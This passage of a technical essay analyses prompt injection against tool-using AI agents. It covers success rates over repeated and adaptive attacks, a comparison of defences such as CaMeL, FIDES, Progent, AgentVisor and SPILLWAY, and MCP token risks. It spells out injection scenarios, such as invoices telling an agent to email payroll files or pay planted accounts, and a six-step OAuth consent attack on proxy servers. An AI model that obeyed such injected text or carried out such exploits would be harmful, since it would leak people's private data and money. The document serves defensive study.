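An attacker can send a hundred emails as easily as one. If each email independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An even chance takes 69 emails.

The table checks the assumption of independence by comparing developers' own measured rates with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

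| Model | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The measured rate is always lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest when the attacker makes many attempts. The likely reason is that success rates differ between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the others. The average for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable scenario, so the overall rate is about 10%, well below the 63% that the formula gives. Whenever scenarios differ like this, applying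 the formula to the average rate overestimates the attacker's success.

This is less comforting for someone in the vulnerable tenth, against whom at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly work. An attacker who can recognise such targets will concentrate on them. The formula also leaves out what attackers learn from earlier attempts, which improves their odds. But a failed attempt can make later ones harder if it alerts the user or leads the provider to block the sender.

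### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the rates above come from attacks prepared in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in cases where the attacker knows the defence. The defences included trained models, special prompts and detectors. For each one, the researchers adjusted their attacks in response to the results, using automated optimisation and search as well as human testers. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

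This is the best reason to distrust a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks. The 12 defences are now at least a year old, so their failure doesn't give a rate for Opus 5.5 or Astra. But it shows that a defence could have a rate like the 1.0% for RAISED on AgentDojo and still offer almost no resistance to a determined attacker.

Dhouib and colleagues tried to test resistance to adaptive attacks using PISmith, a 2026 system that learns to write injections by trying them on the target model. PISmith learns from injections that succeed, but against most combinations of model and defence none did, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers do not count this as evidence of robustness, and they call resistance to adaptive attacks an open question. They are right, because a stronger attacker, or PISmith with a better starting point, might succeed. Their claims cover only attacks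 written without knowledge of the defended model.

The Gray Swan results for Astra have a similar limit. The 1,810 attacks came from competitions in early 2026, well before OpenAI released the model, so the attackers probably couldn't tailor them to Astra. Allowing 15 attempts doesn't make the test adaptive if the attempts come from a fixed collection.

Anthropic has reported an attack success rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker who combines several known techniques. PYMNTS describes this as a meaningful risk. The result is stronger evidence than a low rate on a fixed list of attacks, but it depends on how capable the attacker was. A company that builds both the attacker and the defence may overlook the same weakness in each, which is a reason to have outsiders repeatedly test the current model.

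### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. According to a post by SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning about defences within the model, because current models can't reliably separate data from instructions. Training changes how a model responds to text that mixes the two, but it doesn't create a separate channel for commands, like the one that protects databases from SQL injection.

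Training is still useful because it can make injections less likely to succeed. If 10,000 agents each encounter the same injection once, reducing its success rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the number of misled agents from about 100 to about ten. For an attacker with a single target, the same reduction lowers the chance of success within 100 independent attempts from 63% to about 10%. The attacker would then need 693 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of success, and each extra attempt is another opportunity for someone to notice.

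The reply is weaker when a single successful injection would be disastrous. Maria's company might accept that one in a thousand injections produces a misleading summary, but not that one in a thousand empties its bank account. A lower attack success rate also doesn't justify giving the agent more power. If the rate falls to a tenth of its previous level but the company then lets the agent make payments 20 times as large, the expected loss from payments doubles, assuming the same number of attacks. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as an addition to access control and restricted tools, not a substitute for them.

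Even a model trained to never obey outsiders would still fail when the host labels text incorrectly. If the host marks a stranger's message as the user's, as OpenClaw did with group chats in LivePI, a model trained to rank the user above everyone else will obey the stranger.

The other is an isolation failure with no injected instruction, such as Asana's bug or the flaw in MCP's TypeScript library that could send Maria's salary figures to Tom's agent. RAISED would train Tom's agent to handle that result as the original model does, which might mean summarising the salaries for him. Even if a better model withheld the figures because they looked wrong, they would already be in Tom's session. Only the people who maintain the server or its library can fix that error.

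## The case for limiting what a misled agent can do

Many security researchers assume that a model will eventually follow an injected instruction, and they try to limit the damage when it does. Their designs check each tool call outside the model that proposed it, much as an operating system checks whether a program has permission to open a file, regardless of the reason for the request.

The main argument for this approach is that if a fixed rule prevents a stranger's text from choosing who receives a payment, adaptive attackers like those in *The Attacker Moves Second* can't get around it by changing the text. But a fixed rule also blocks some things users want, and somebody has to write it and tell the software which text came from a stranger.

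### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes the original design. Suppose Maria asks her agent to email Tom the total of the March invoices:

1. A planning model takes Maria's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the invoices, extracts the amount from each, adds them up and emails Tom the total. The planning model never reads an invoice.
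2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the amount from an invoice, a separate, quarantined model reads the invoice. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that inspects these records and allows or refuses the call.

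If an invoice contains an instruction to email the payroll file, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no way to send email. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the program stays the same. The attacker can only change the value that the quarantined model returns.

Separating the two models isn't enough to prevent a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a dual-LLM agent without CaMeL's records. An injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the program sends as planned. The notes leak even though the attacker has added no tool call. With CaMeL's records, the policy can detect that the reply contains material its recipient may not read.

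### Labels for trust and permitted readers

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by source and permitted readers and checks the labels before the agent acts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels to computer-security research from 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies them in FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual loop in which the agent chooses one call at a time.

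A label in FIDES has two parts. One is trusted or untrusted, and the other is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If $t$ is the trust part and $R$ the set of readers, then

$$(t_1,R_1)\sqcup(t_2,R_2)=(t_1\sqcup t_2,\;R_1\cap R_2).$$

FIDES gives a model's answer the combined label of the whole context, because it is hard to determine which parts of the context influenced the answer. For example, if Maria, Tom and Ana may read one file, and Tom, Ana and Luis may read another, only Tom and Ana may read a summary of both.

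The software applies up to two rules before a tool call. A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if both its arguments and the decision to make it are trusted. A call that sends out data may go ahead only if everyone in its audience $C$ is among the data's permitted readers $R$, so that $C\subseteq R$. Neither rule depends on whether the data looks like an attack.

### One task, call by call

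Suppose Maria's company publishes its invoicing software, and a stranger reports a bug in a public issue on GitHub. Maria asks her agent to read the issue, look up the feature in a design file that only she and Tom may read, and reply in a comment. The issue also contains an injection meant to obtain the file's contents.

The host connects to GitHub through MCP, and a wrapper around each tool labels its results. With a simple agent loop, the labels change as follows:

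| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Maria makes her request | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| The agent reads the public issue | Untrusted, everyone | Untrusted, everyone |
| The agent reads the private file | Trusted, Maria and Tom | Untrusted, Maria and Tom |
| The agent tries to post a comment | Untrusted, Maria and Tom | The software refuses the call |

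The software allows both reads because they change nothing and send nothing private out. The comment breaks both rules, because a stranger's text may have influenced the decision to post it and the public isn't allowed to read the file. The software therefore blocks the comment, and the file stays private even if the model has obeyed the injection.

This simple loop would also refuse a harmless comment thanking the stranger, because the context became untrusted when the agent read the issue. FIDES avoids this by storing the issue and the private file in variables and giving the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model's context remains trusted, so it can still decide to post a comment, and a quarantined model can write the text. The policy can accept untrusted text in a comment as long as the decisions about whether and where to post it are trusted. It would therefore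 allow a comment based only on the issue, but not one based on the private file.

Maria wanted a reply based on the private file, so FIDES has blocked her task along with the attack. A policy could make an exception by applying only the trust rule. Costa and colleagues reason that when a trusted context leads to the release of private information, the release is presumably intentional. The comment would pass that rule only if the quarantined model wrote it from the file alone, without the stranger's issue.

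### Rules on calls instead of labels on data

Following data through every step requires changes to the agent itself. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts a module between the agent and its tools. The module checks the tool name and arguments of each call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that name.

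Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether sets of logical conditions are compatible, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. It automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but any expansion needs approval. If a later email tells the model to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may propose a rule that allows it, but the solver will identify the proposal as an expansion.

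This guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the approver will decide well. Progent can also approve every expansion automatically, which removes most of the protection. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of rule changes needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that Progent depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The solver partly addresses the second objection.

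Progent checks where a comment goes but not where its text came from, so in Maria's GitHub task, a rule allowing the agent to comment on that issue with any text would also allow a comment containing the private file.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a design guideline and doesn't track data either. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the agent should start a new session with a fresh context. The rule resembles Willison's three-part combination but also covers payments and deletions. It needs no labels but is very coarse. Maria's GitHub task has all three properties before the agent reads anything, so it would need supervision even if nobody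 had planted an injection. Two properties can also be enough for some harm, such as the embarrassing public comment from Maria's intake session.

### Flow rules at an MCP gateway

Maria may use a commercial host whose agent loop she can't change. SAMOS, described in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, addresses this by placing a gateway between the host and its MCP servers. It labels each tool rather than each piece of data. Each tool has one label for whether it reads confidential sources and another for whether it writes to confidential destinations, and each label is either high or low. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and the administrator who deploys the server can change them.

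The gateway also tracks the session's confidentiality level, which starts low and changes with the tools the agent calls. Ntousakis applies this to the GitHub attack from the Pacman demonstration. The agent reads the public issue, which marks the session as public. When it then tries to read a private repository, the gateway blocks the request.

FIDES would allow that read and stop the later attempt to publish. SAMOS would refuse the read itself, which would also prevent Maria's agent from consulting the private file for any purpose after reading the issue. The rule works in this case because the untrusted text is public, but untrusted text can also be private. A supplier's invoice may arrive in a private mailbox, which SAMOS would label high even though an outsider wrote the text. The agent could then read the payroll files, and only the label on the tool that sends data out would prevent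 a leak.

Labelling whole tools causes another difficulty, because GitHub's file-reading tool works with both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each result or splitting it into public and private tools. SAMOS also relies on the tools behaving as declared. The only evidence for it is the case study, which includes no attack success rate, task completion rate or running time.

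### A second model that audits calls

Fixed rules can't easily determine whether a call fits what the user asked for. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentVisor* that models can often identify an injection when asked about it, yet still follow it while using tools. They treat the working agent as untrusted and have a separate auditor model judge whether each proposed call fits the user's request.

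The auditor receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a shortened history of earlier calls with brief summaries of their results, but not the documents themselves. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. Developers don't have to write a separate policy, because the auditor works from their instructions and the user's request.

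If a call fails, the auditor explains the problem and the agent proposes a corrected call. When Ying and colleagues removed the correction step and just blocked bad calls, the agent completed 13.33% of users' tasks under indirect attack, compared with 66.67% with correction. But the corrected call runs without another audit, so a mistake in it goes through.

AgentVisor is therefore a hybrid. The software always submits the first proposal to an audit, but the verdict comes from a model that an attacker may be able to mislead. The auditor can't read the attacker's document, but it reads arguments that the misled agent wrote, and summaries that may repeat some of the attacker's text. The adaptive test used injections with instructions to ignore the defence's security check, and none succeeded. These attacks were fairly simple, and the researchers excluded computer-optimised ones.

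### Checking where an action goes

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies less on a model's judgement. Tools often return structured data, such as an email with a separate field for the sender's address, while an injection usually sits in the body. The software therefore lists the people, accounts and channels that appear in such fields. When a recipient appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request, the software normally allows the call only if the recipient is on the list and doesn't also appear in free text. A few fixed rules cover recipients whom the user mentioned indirectly.

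Maria's agent could reply to a supplier's email, because the address comes from the sender field, but it couldn't pay an account number that appears only in the text of an invoice. This restriction blocks payments to a planted account number, but also to a genuine one from a new supplier.

Two further components recover some of the lost work. Before the agent reads a tool result, a filter with fixed rules removes text that looks like an instruction, including claims that a payee's account has changed. A language model can then reconsider some refused calls, but never one whose recipient was in the removed text. This restriction was necessary because, without the filter, the model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when a user asked the agent to pay a bill.

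SPILLWAY trusts the tools and the types of data they declare, so it does not protect against a malicious MCP server that puts an attacker's address in a sender field. Its policy is a fixed list of verbs and argument names that identify each tool's role, and someone has to declare the roles of new tools.

The results are good, though one of the filter's rules was written for the template used in the benchmark's standard attack. No attack in 2,847 cases redirected an action to the attacker. In tests with one model, the target check stopped every attack even with the judging model off. Injections from PISmith, the attack-writing system that Dhouib and colleagues used, succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% against an undefended agent. Injections that another system had optimised against a different defence succeeded 1.4% of the time. The attackers had not adapted any of these injections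 to SPILLWAY.

### The useful work these designs lose

The four designs with measured results were all tested on AgentDojo, but with different models and attacks, so the table is more useful for comparing each design with its own baseline than for ranking them:

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with it | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
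| FIDES, with GPT-4o | 152 and 0 attacks | 84.3% and 50.0% | Extra model calls, not measured |
| Progent, tested by Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% | Roughly unchanged | 6% of rule changes need approval |
| Progent, tested by Lim and colleagues on three small models | 30.5% and 3.1% | 54.0% and 43.7% | About 6 to 9 model calls per task in two settings |
| AgentVisor, with GPT-4o and the most effective attack | 45.1% and 0.7% | 85.0% and 85.0% | 41% more time per task |
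| SPILLWAY, on the same three small models | 30.5% and 0% | 54.0% and 52.2% | Less than one model call and half a second per task |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same kind of checks. That agent completed 41.9% of tasks on average across AgentDojo's four settings. Without the checks, it completed 84.3%, about 34 percentage points more than FIDES with GPT-4o.

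Some of this loss comes from the model rather than the rules. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that made its context untrusted. OpenAI's o1 used the variables better, raising completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current models may lose less. But even a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids, such as reading a file of instructions and making the payment it describes.

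The result of zero successful attacks also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test the rules, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't have a list of all future attacks.

The no-attack comparison that gives AgentVisor an unchanged 85.0% seems to use 40 tasks rather than AgentDojo's full 97, because all its completion rates are multiples of 2.5 points. If so, a difference of one task would change the rate by 2.5 points, making the 85.0% less precise than it looks. Progent's two results differ partly because Lim and colleagues had each small model write its own rules. In their tests, injections optimised against Progent succeeded in 10% to 12% of cases, so a design with deterministic checks can still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks if a model writes the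 rules.

### What the guarantees leave out

Costa and colleagues prove that a system like FIDES can prevent direct flows of secret data, but not indirect ones. Suppose an agent opens a public ticket only if a salary exceeds €100,000. The ticket doesn't state the salary, but its existence reveals that the salary exceeds that amount. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read anything private, which they consider too restrictive.

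CaMeL has similar gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a program that changes a value only if a secret condition holds. When the condition is false, CaMeL doesn't label the unchanged value, even though seeing that it didn't change reveals that the condition was false. The paper finds another leak in the ordinary Python code that restarts the interpreter after an error, because CaMeL doesn't track data there. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that affect them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that this mode is designed to close the gap, but the paper doesn't model the mode. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language built for security, because features such as error handling make strong guarantees difficult.

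An attacker can also corrupt data without changing the plan. If Maria asks for a summary of three emails, one of them can contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent still makes the right calls in the right order, but it sends Tom an empty summary. In a payment task, a dishonest supplier can change the amount or the account number that the quarantined model extracts. A policy can require trusted values for both, but then the agent can't pay from an invoice unless it gets them from a trusted source, such as the company's approved supplier list. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2026 attack called agent data injection, which puts fake metadata in untrusted text. It defeated most of the defences tested, though not CaMeL's strict policy.

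Other tasks need a plan that depends on untrusted content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a fundamental limit of separating planning from reading, because when the required steps are in an untrusted document, a planner that can't read it can't include them in its plan. By Costa and colleagues' classification, about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks have this kind of dependence, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack.

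FIDES handles some of these tasks by requiring the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form. To schedule a meeting requested by email, the planner first asks that model whether the email contains a request, and accepts only yes or no. It then has the model extract the date, and passes the date to the calendar without reading it. The email can still influence the decision, but a yes or no can't contain an injected instruction.

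A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight actions at most three. An attacker can still choose the most harmful of the permitted answers. The attacker's influence also accumulates, because ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 outcomes. A cautious policy would therefore limit both the form of these answers and the number an agent may act on.

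This method also requires the planner to choose the right question in advance. In the earlier example of a replacement invoice, FIDES can produce the correct list if the planner asks whether each invoice cancels another. Otherwise, the cancelled invoice stays on Maria's list.

For MCP, the largest gap is in the tool descriptions, which Costa and colleagues assume are trusted. FIDES therefore doesn't protect against the poisoned descriptions in MCPTox. A host could label a stranger's tool descriptions as untrusted, but the planner needs to read them to choose a tool. Its context would then be untrusted from the start, and the software would refuse every consequential call.

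### Labels in the next session

If an attacker uses an invoice to plant a false bank account in the agent's notes, labels can protect a payment in a later session only if they are still attached to the note. In the formal model behind FIDES, data that a tool writes takes on the combined label of the call and everything the tool read. A later session would therefore treat the note as untrusted if the store had kept its label. An ordinary notes file contains only text, so the host would have to restore the label from elsewhere, perhaps from the signed records that some memory defences keep. CaMeL has the same problem when a program saves a value outside its interpreter. Costa and colleagues didn't test FIDES across sessions.

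SAMOS starts a new session at the low level each time a client connects to a server. This protocol session may not match one of Maria's conversations. The notes tool keeps its label, but the label shows only whether the notes are confidential and can't mark an individual note as a stranger's work.

Progent and AgentVisor have no data labels to preserve. Progent writes new rules for each request, so an old note can't make a forbidden tool available without approval. But if the new rules allow payments to any account, the note can still supply a false account number. AgentVisor's auditor compares the call with Maria's current request. If she didn't specify an account, the auditor may have nothing to compare the false number with.

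SPILLWAY would treat an account number in a free-text note as unapproved and normally refuse the payment. A structured store is riskier because if one session saves a stranger's address in Maria's contacts, a later session may receive it in an address field, where it looks like a legitimate contact. The software would need to record where the contact came from, since the field's type doesn't show this.

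### Splitting the work among agents

A company can also limit what an injection can do by giving different agents separate contexts and tools. CaMeL's quarantined model is an extreme case, with no tools. But an agent that sees only part of a task has less information to judge whether the task is harmful.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured this effect by giving harmful requests to single agents and to teams. In most teams, a coordinator divided the work among specialists, each with only some of the tools. In a chain, each agent passed its output to the next. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

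| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coordinator and one other agent | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% |
| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% |
| Coordinator and four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
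| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |

The browser team with two specialists completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent and did slightly better on ordinary ones, so a company that tested only ordinary work would have seen an improvement. Hagag and colleagues suggest this happens because each specialist receives a small, innocent-looking instruction and no agent assesses the whole task. Letting the agents share memory didn't reliably help. In coding, it raised the rate of completed harmful tasks from 17.5% to 23.8% for the team with a coordinator and four specialists, but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% for a team whose members communicated directly.

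The choice of model mattered too. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks when the researchers varied the agents' roles.

In these tests, the user was the attacker. Hagag and colleagues didn't test indirect injections or teams with a separate policy check, so the results don't show that splitting Maria's work would make a malicious invoice more effective. They do show a conflict with the case for training, which relies on the model receiving both Maria's request and the invoice. A specialist that receives only an instruction to send a file to an address has no information about whether Maria wanted it sent. The check on that call therefore has to use information the specialist lacks, such as Maria's original request or the file's permitted readers.

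The agents also have to exchange results, and a free-text message can carry an injection between them, as the notes file did between Maria's two sessions. Ntousakis proposes that an agent working with confidential data could start a separate agent to consult public sources. To keep the two apart, the software would have to label the second agent's reply as untrusted and, where possible, restrict it to a fixed form, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

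## The case for narrow permissions and user approval

If Maria's agent has no access to the payroll file, no instruction hidden in an invoice can make it email that file to a supplier. Least privilege is the old security rule that a program should have only the permissions its current task needs. Unlike information-flow labels, it doesn't require a record of where each piece of text came from, and it doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. But someone has to decide which permissions a task needs, which is difficult when an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

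### Three checks that an injected call can pass

Before carrying out a call, a server should check that the token was issued for that server, that it carries the required scope, and that the principal owns the requested object or is allowed to use it. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. For example, a `files:read` scope shows that Maria may read files, but not that she may read Tom's.

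Suppose Maria's client holds a token with the `files:read` scope for the company's file server:

| Request to the file server | Right server? | Right scope? | May Maria use the file? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a March invoice, as Maria asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Open an invoice with a token meant for the mail server | No | | | Refused |
| Change an invoice | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
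| Open Tom's salary review | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open the payroll file, as an injection told the agent to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The injected request passes every check because none of them verifies who wrote the text that prompted the call. But if Maria's token covered only the March folder, the server would refuse to open the payroll file.

### A token for one repository

In the attack that leaked private GitHub repositories through the Pacman project, different tokens would have led to these results:

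| What the token permits | Read the planted issue | Read private repositories | Publish a pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, whole account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading only, whole account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading and writing, Pacman repository only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reading only, Pacman repository only | Yes | No | No |

Each of the narrower tokens stops this leak even if the model fully obeys the injection, but they leave different risks. With read-only access to the whole account, the private text still enters the agent's context, and the agent could send it out through another server, such as one for email. With write access to the Pacman repository, the agent could propose a malicious change to the game. With the narrowest token, the attacker can mislead the agent about the public issues but can't make it do anything else on GitHub. That token would have been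 enough, since the user had only asked to see those issues.

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), cites this attack as an example of missing fine-grained control. It describes users granting GitHub's MCP server blanket access, letting its tools read and write across public and private repositories. MCP doesn't require this, since GitHub also issues tokens limited to chosen repositories and actions. People grant blanket access because one broad token is quicker to set up than a narrow one for each job.

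### Token passthrough

Many MCP servers are a thin layer over another company's service, such as an online storage provider. The simplest way to build one is to accept a token for the storage service and forward it, which MCP calls token passthrough:

1. Maria's client obtains a token that the storage provider issued for its own service.
2. The client sends this token to the MCP server.
3. The MCP server accepts the token without checking which service it was issued for.
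4. The MCP server forwards the same token to the storage provider, which carries out the request.

This setup lets the client use the token directly with the storage provider and bypass any limits or checks in the MCP server, though the user gets the right files and sees nothing wrong. The MCP server may be unable to read the token and so can't tell its clients apart, and the provider's logs may show the requests as coming from someone else. Anyone who steals such a token can take data through the MCP server. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token to access the others.

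MCP therefore forbids servers to accept any token that wasn't issued for them. In a correct setup, Maria's client has a token for the MCP server, and the MCP server has a separate one for the storage provider. A thief who steals the client's token can't use it at the provider. This doesn't stop a prompt injection, because the MCP server will still make the call that the misled agent requests.

### A consent attack on proxy servers

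Using separate tokens creates a different problem when one MCP server represents many clients. Suppose Maria's company runs a proxy server that connects MCP hosts to an online calendar. The calendar provider knows the proxy by a single client ID, whichever host is behind it. The proxy lets new clients register themselves automatically. When Maria first connects, the provider asks for her consent and stores a cookie in her browser, so that it needn't ask again for the same client ID. If the proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each client, an attacker can exploit her earlier approval:

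1. The attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy, giving the attacker's own website as the return address.
2. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts an authorisation request for this client.
3. Maria clicks the link. The provider finds the cookie for the proxy and skips the consent screen.
4. The provider sends an authorisation code to the proxy, which creates its own code for the malicious client.
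5. The proxy sends that code, through Maria's browser, to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can now use Maria's calendar through the proxy.

This is a confused deputy without a language model. Maria did give her consent, but to a different client.

To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the provider. For a new client, the proxy must show its own consent page, which names the client, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token. That address must exactly match the registered one. Other sites must not be able to embed the page or submit its form on Maria's behalf, and any cookie that records her consent must apply only to that client.

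The proxy must also create a random, single-use value called `state` and check it when the provider sends Maria back. It must not set the cookie that holds this value until she approves. If it set the cookie earlier, an attacker could craft a link that bypassed the consent page.

These rules are precise enough for a developer to test, but they still depend on Maria noticing an unfamiliar client, and the name on the page can mislead her. Under a newer scheme, a client identifies itself by the address of a document on its developer's website. A malicious program on Maria's computer can give the address of a well-known client's document and receive the code itself, because the document can't be used to verify which local program is listening. Maria would then see a name she trusts, so authorisation servers should warn her when the code will go only to a program on her own computer.

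### Permissions that grow with use

An attacker may obtain a token from a log file or a computer's memory. If that token has broad scopes such as `files:*` and `admin:*`, the attacker immediately gets all the access they grant, and revoking the token interrupts all of the user's work. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends scope minimisation, in which the client starts with a small set of low-risk scopes and the server requests another when the agent first tries something that requires it.

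When asking for permission, the server can name only the scope for the current action, add related scopes that people often use together, or also include any that the client may need soon. The guidance recommends adding related scopes to reduce interruptions. This is a reasonable compromise, but the recommended request is wider than the current action needs.

If the server doesn't name a scope in its first reply, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, so in practice the server's developer decides how narrow the default request is. The guidance defends this as consistent with least privilege because the user and the authorisation server can still decide what to grant. That defence is weak, since the same guidance warns that users abandon dialogs with too many scopes and that servers shouldn't publish every scope they have.

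Because each request for more scopes includes the earlier ones, scopes also accumulate. If $S_{n-1}$ is the earlier set and $C_n$ contains the scopes in the new request, the client asks for

$$S_n=S_{n-1}\cup C_n.$$

This set of permissions can grow but never shrink. Suppose Maria grants `files:write` on Monday so that the agent can correct an invoice. On Thursday she opens a new conversation about hiring, and the host reuses the same authorisation, which carries Monday's permission into the new session. If an applicant's CV contains an injection, the agent that reads it can change files, although nothing Maria asked for on Thursday requires that.

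A host could prevent this by keeping a separate set of scopes for each agent session and discarding it when the session ends. The guidance makes the client responsible for accumulating scopes but doesn't tie the set to a conversation. With separate sets, Maria would have to grant `files:write` again the next time she corrected an invoice.

### Short-lived and task-specific tokens

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft. If a token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in yesterday's log can't use it. A short lifetime gives little protection against injection unless the token's permissions are also narrow, because the agent already has the token and can send a file within seconds. If the client can renew the token without asking Maria, the agent may keep the same permissions for weeks.

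A task-specific token would limit both what the agent can access and for how long, for example to reading the March folder until the conversation ends. Those limits are hard to choose. Maria knows what she wants but may not know which files the agent will need. An administrator can prepare permissions for routine jobs, but not for a request nobody expected. A model can work out permissions from the request, as in Progent. It should do so before the agent reads any invoice, because an injection in one may influence the choice.

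Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to MCP, lets an employer decide which connections to allow. Maria signs in to the host through her company's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. When the host needs to use the file server, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider that identifies Maria, the host and the server's authorisation service. The provider issues the statement only if company policy allows the connection. The host then exchanges the statement for an access token, and Maria never sees a separate consent screen for the file server.

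This arrangement makes sense for a company because an administrator can withdraw access in one place, and an employee can't approve a forbidden connection by clicking too quickly. However, the policy covers a user, a host and a server, not Maria's current task. A policy that lets accountants read company files still lets the agent open the payroll file during a conversation about invoices.

### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

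The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no standard way to authorise a client to use a remote server. The March 2025 version added OAuth-based authorisation, in which an MCP server could also issue the tokens it accepted. The June 2025 version separated these roles, so an MCP server accepts tokens from an authorisation server, and the client must state which MCP server each token is for. This made the audience check in the table above practical. The June specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also had sections on confused deputies and on restricting what a token may do.

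The November 2025 version added ways for a server to request more scopes during use and for a client to identify itself with a document on its website. The 2026 guidance, written for a protocol without sessions, covers state handles and also the mix-up attack. When a client uses many authorisation servers, an attacker who runs one of them may trick the client into sending the attacker a code that an honest server issued. The client now has to compare the issuer named in the reply with the server it recorded at the start. This check works only if the honest server includes its name in the reply.

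Most of these changes make it clearer which client, server and user a token belongs to. They help against theft and impersonation, but a token still doesn't have to be tied to a particular conversation.

### What deployed servers use

Many developers don't use this scheme. In October 2025, Skverer published *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey for Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents. He collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file. The headline figure of more than 5,200 servers is too high, because about 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600.

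The credentials mentioned in the README files were as follows:

| Credential | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Static API keys or access tokens | about 53% |
| OAuth | about 8.5% |
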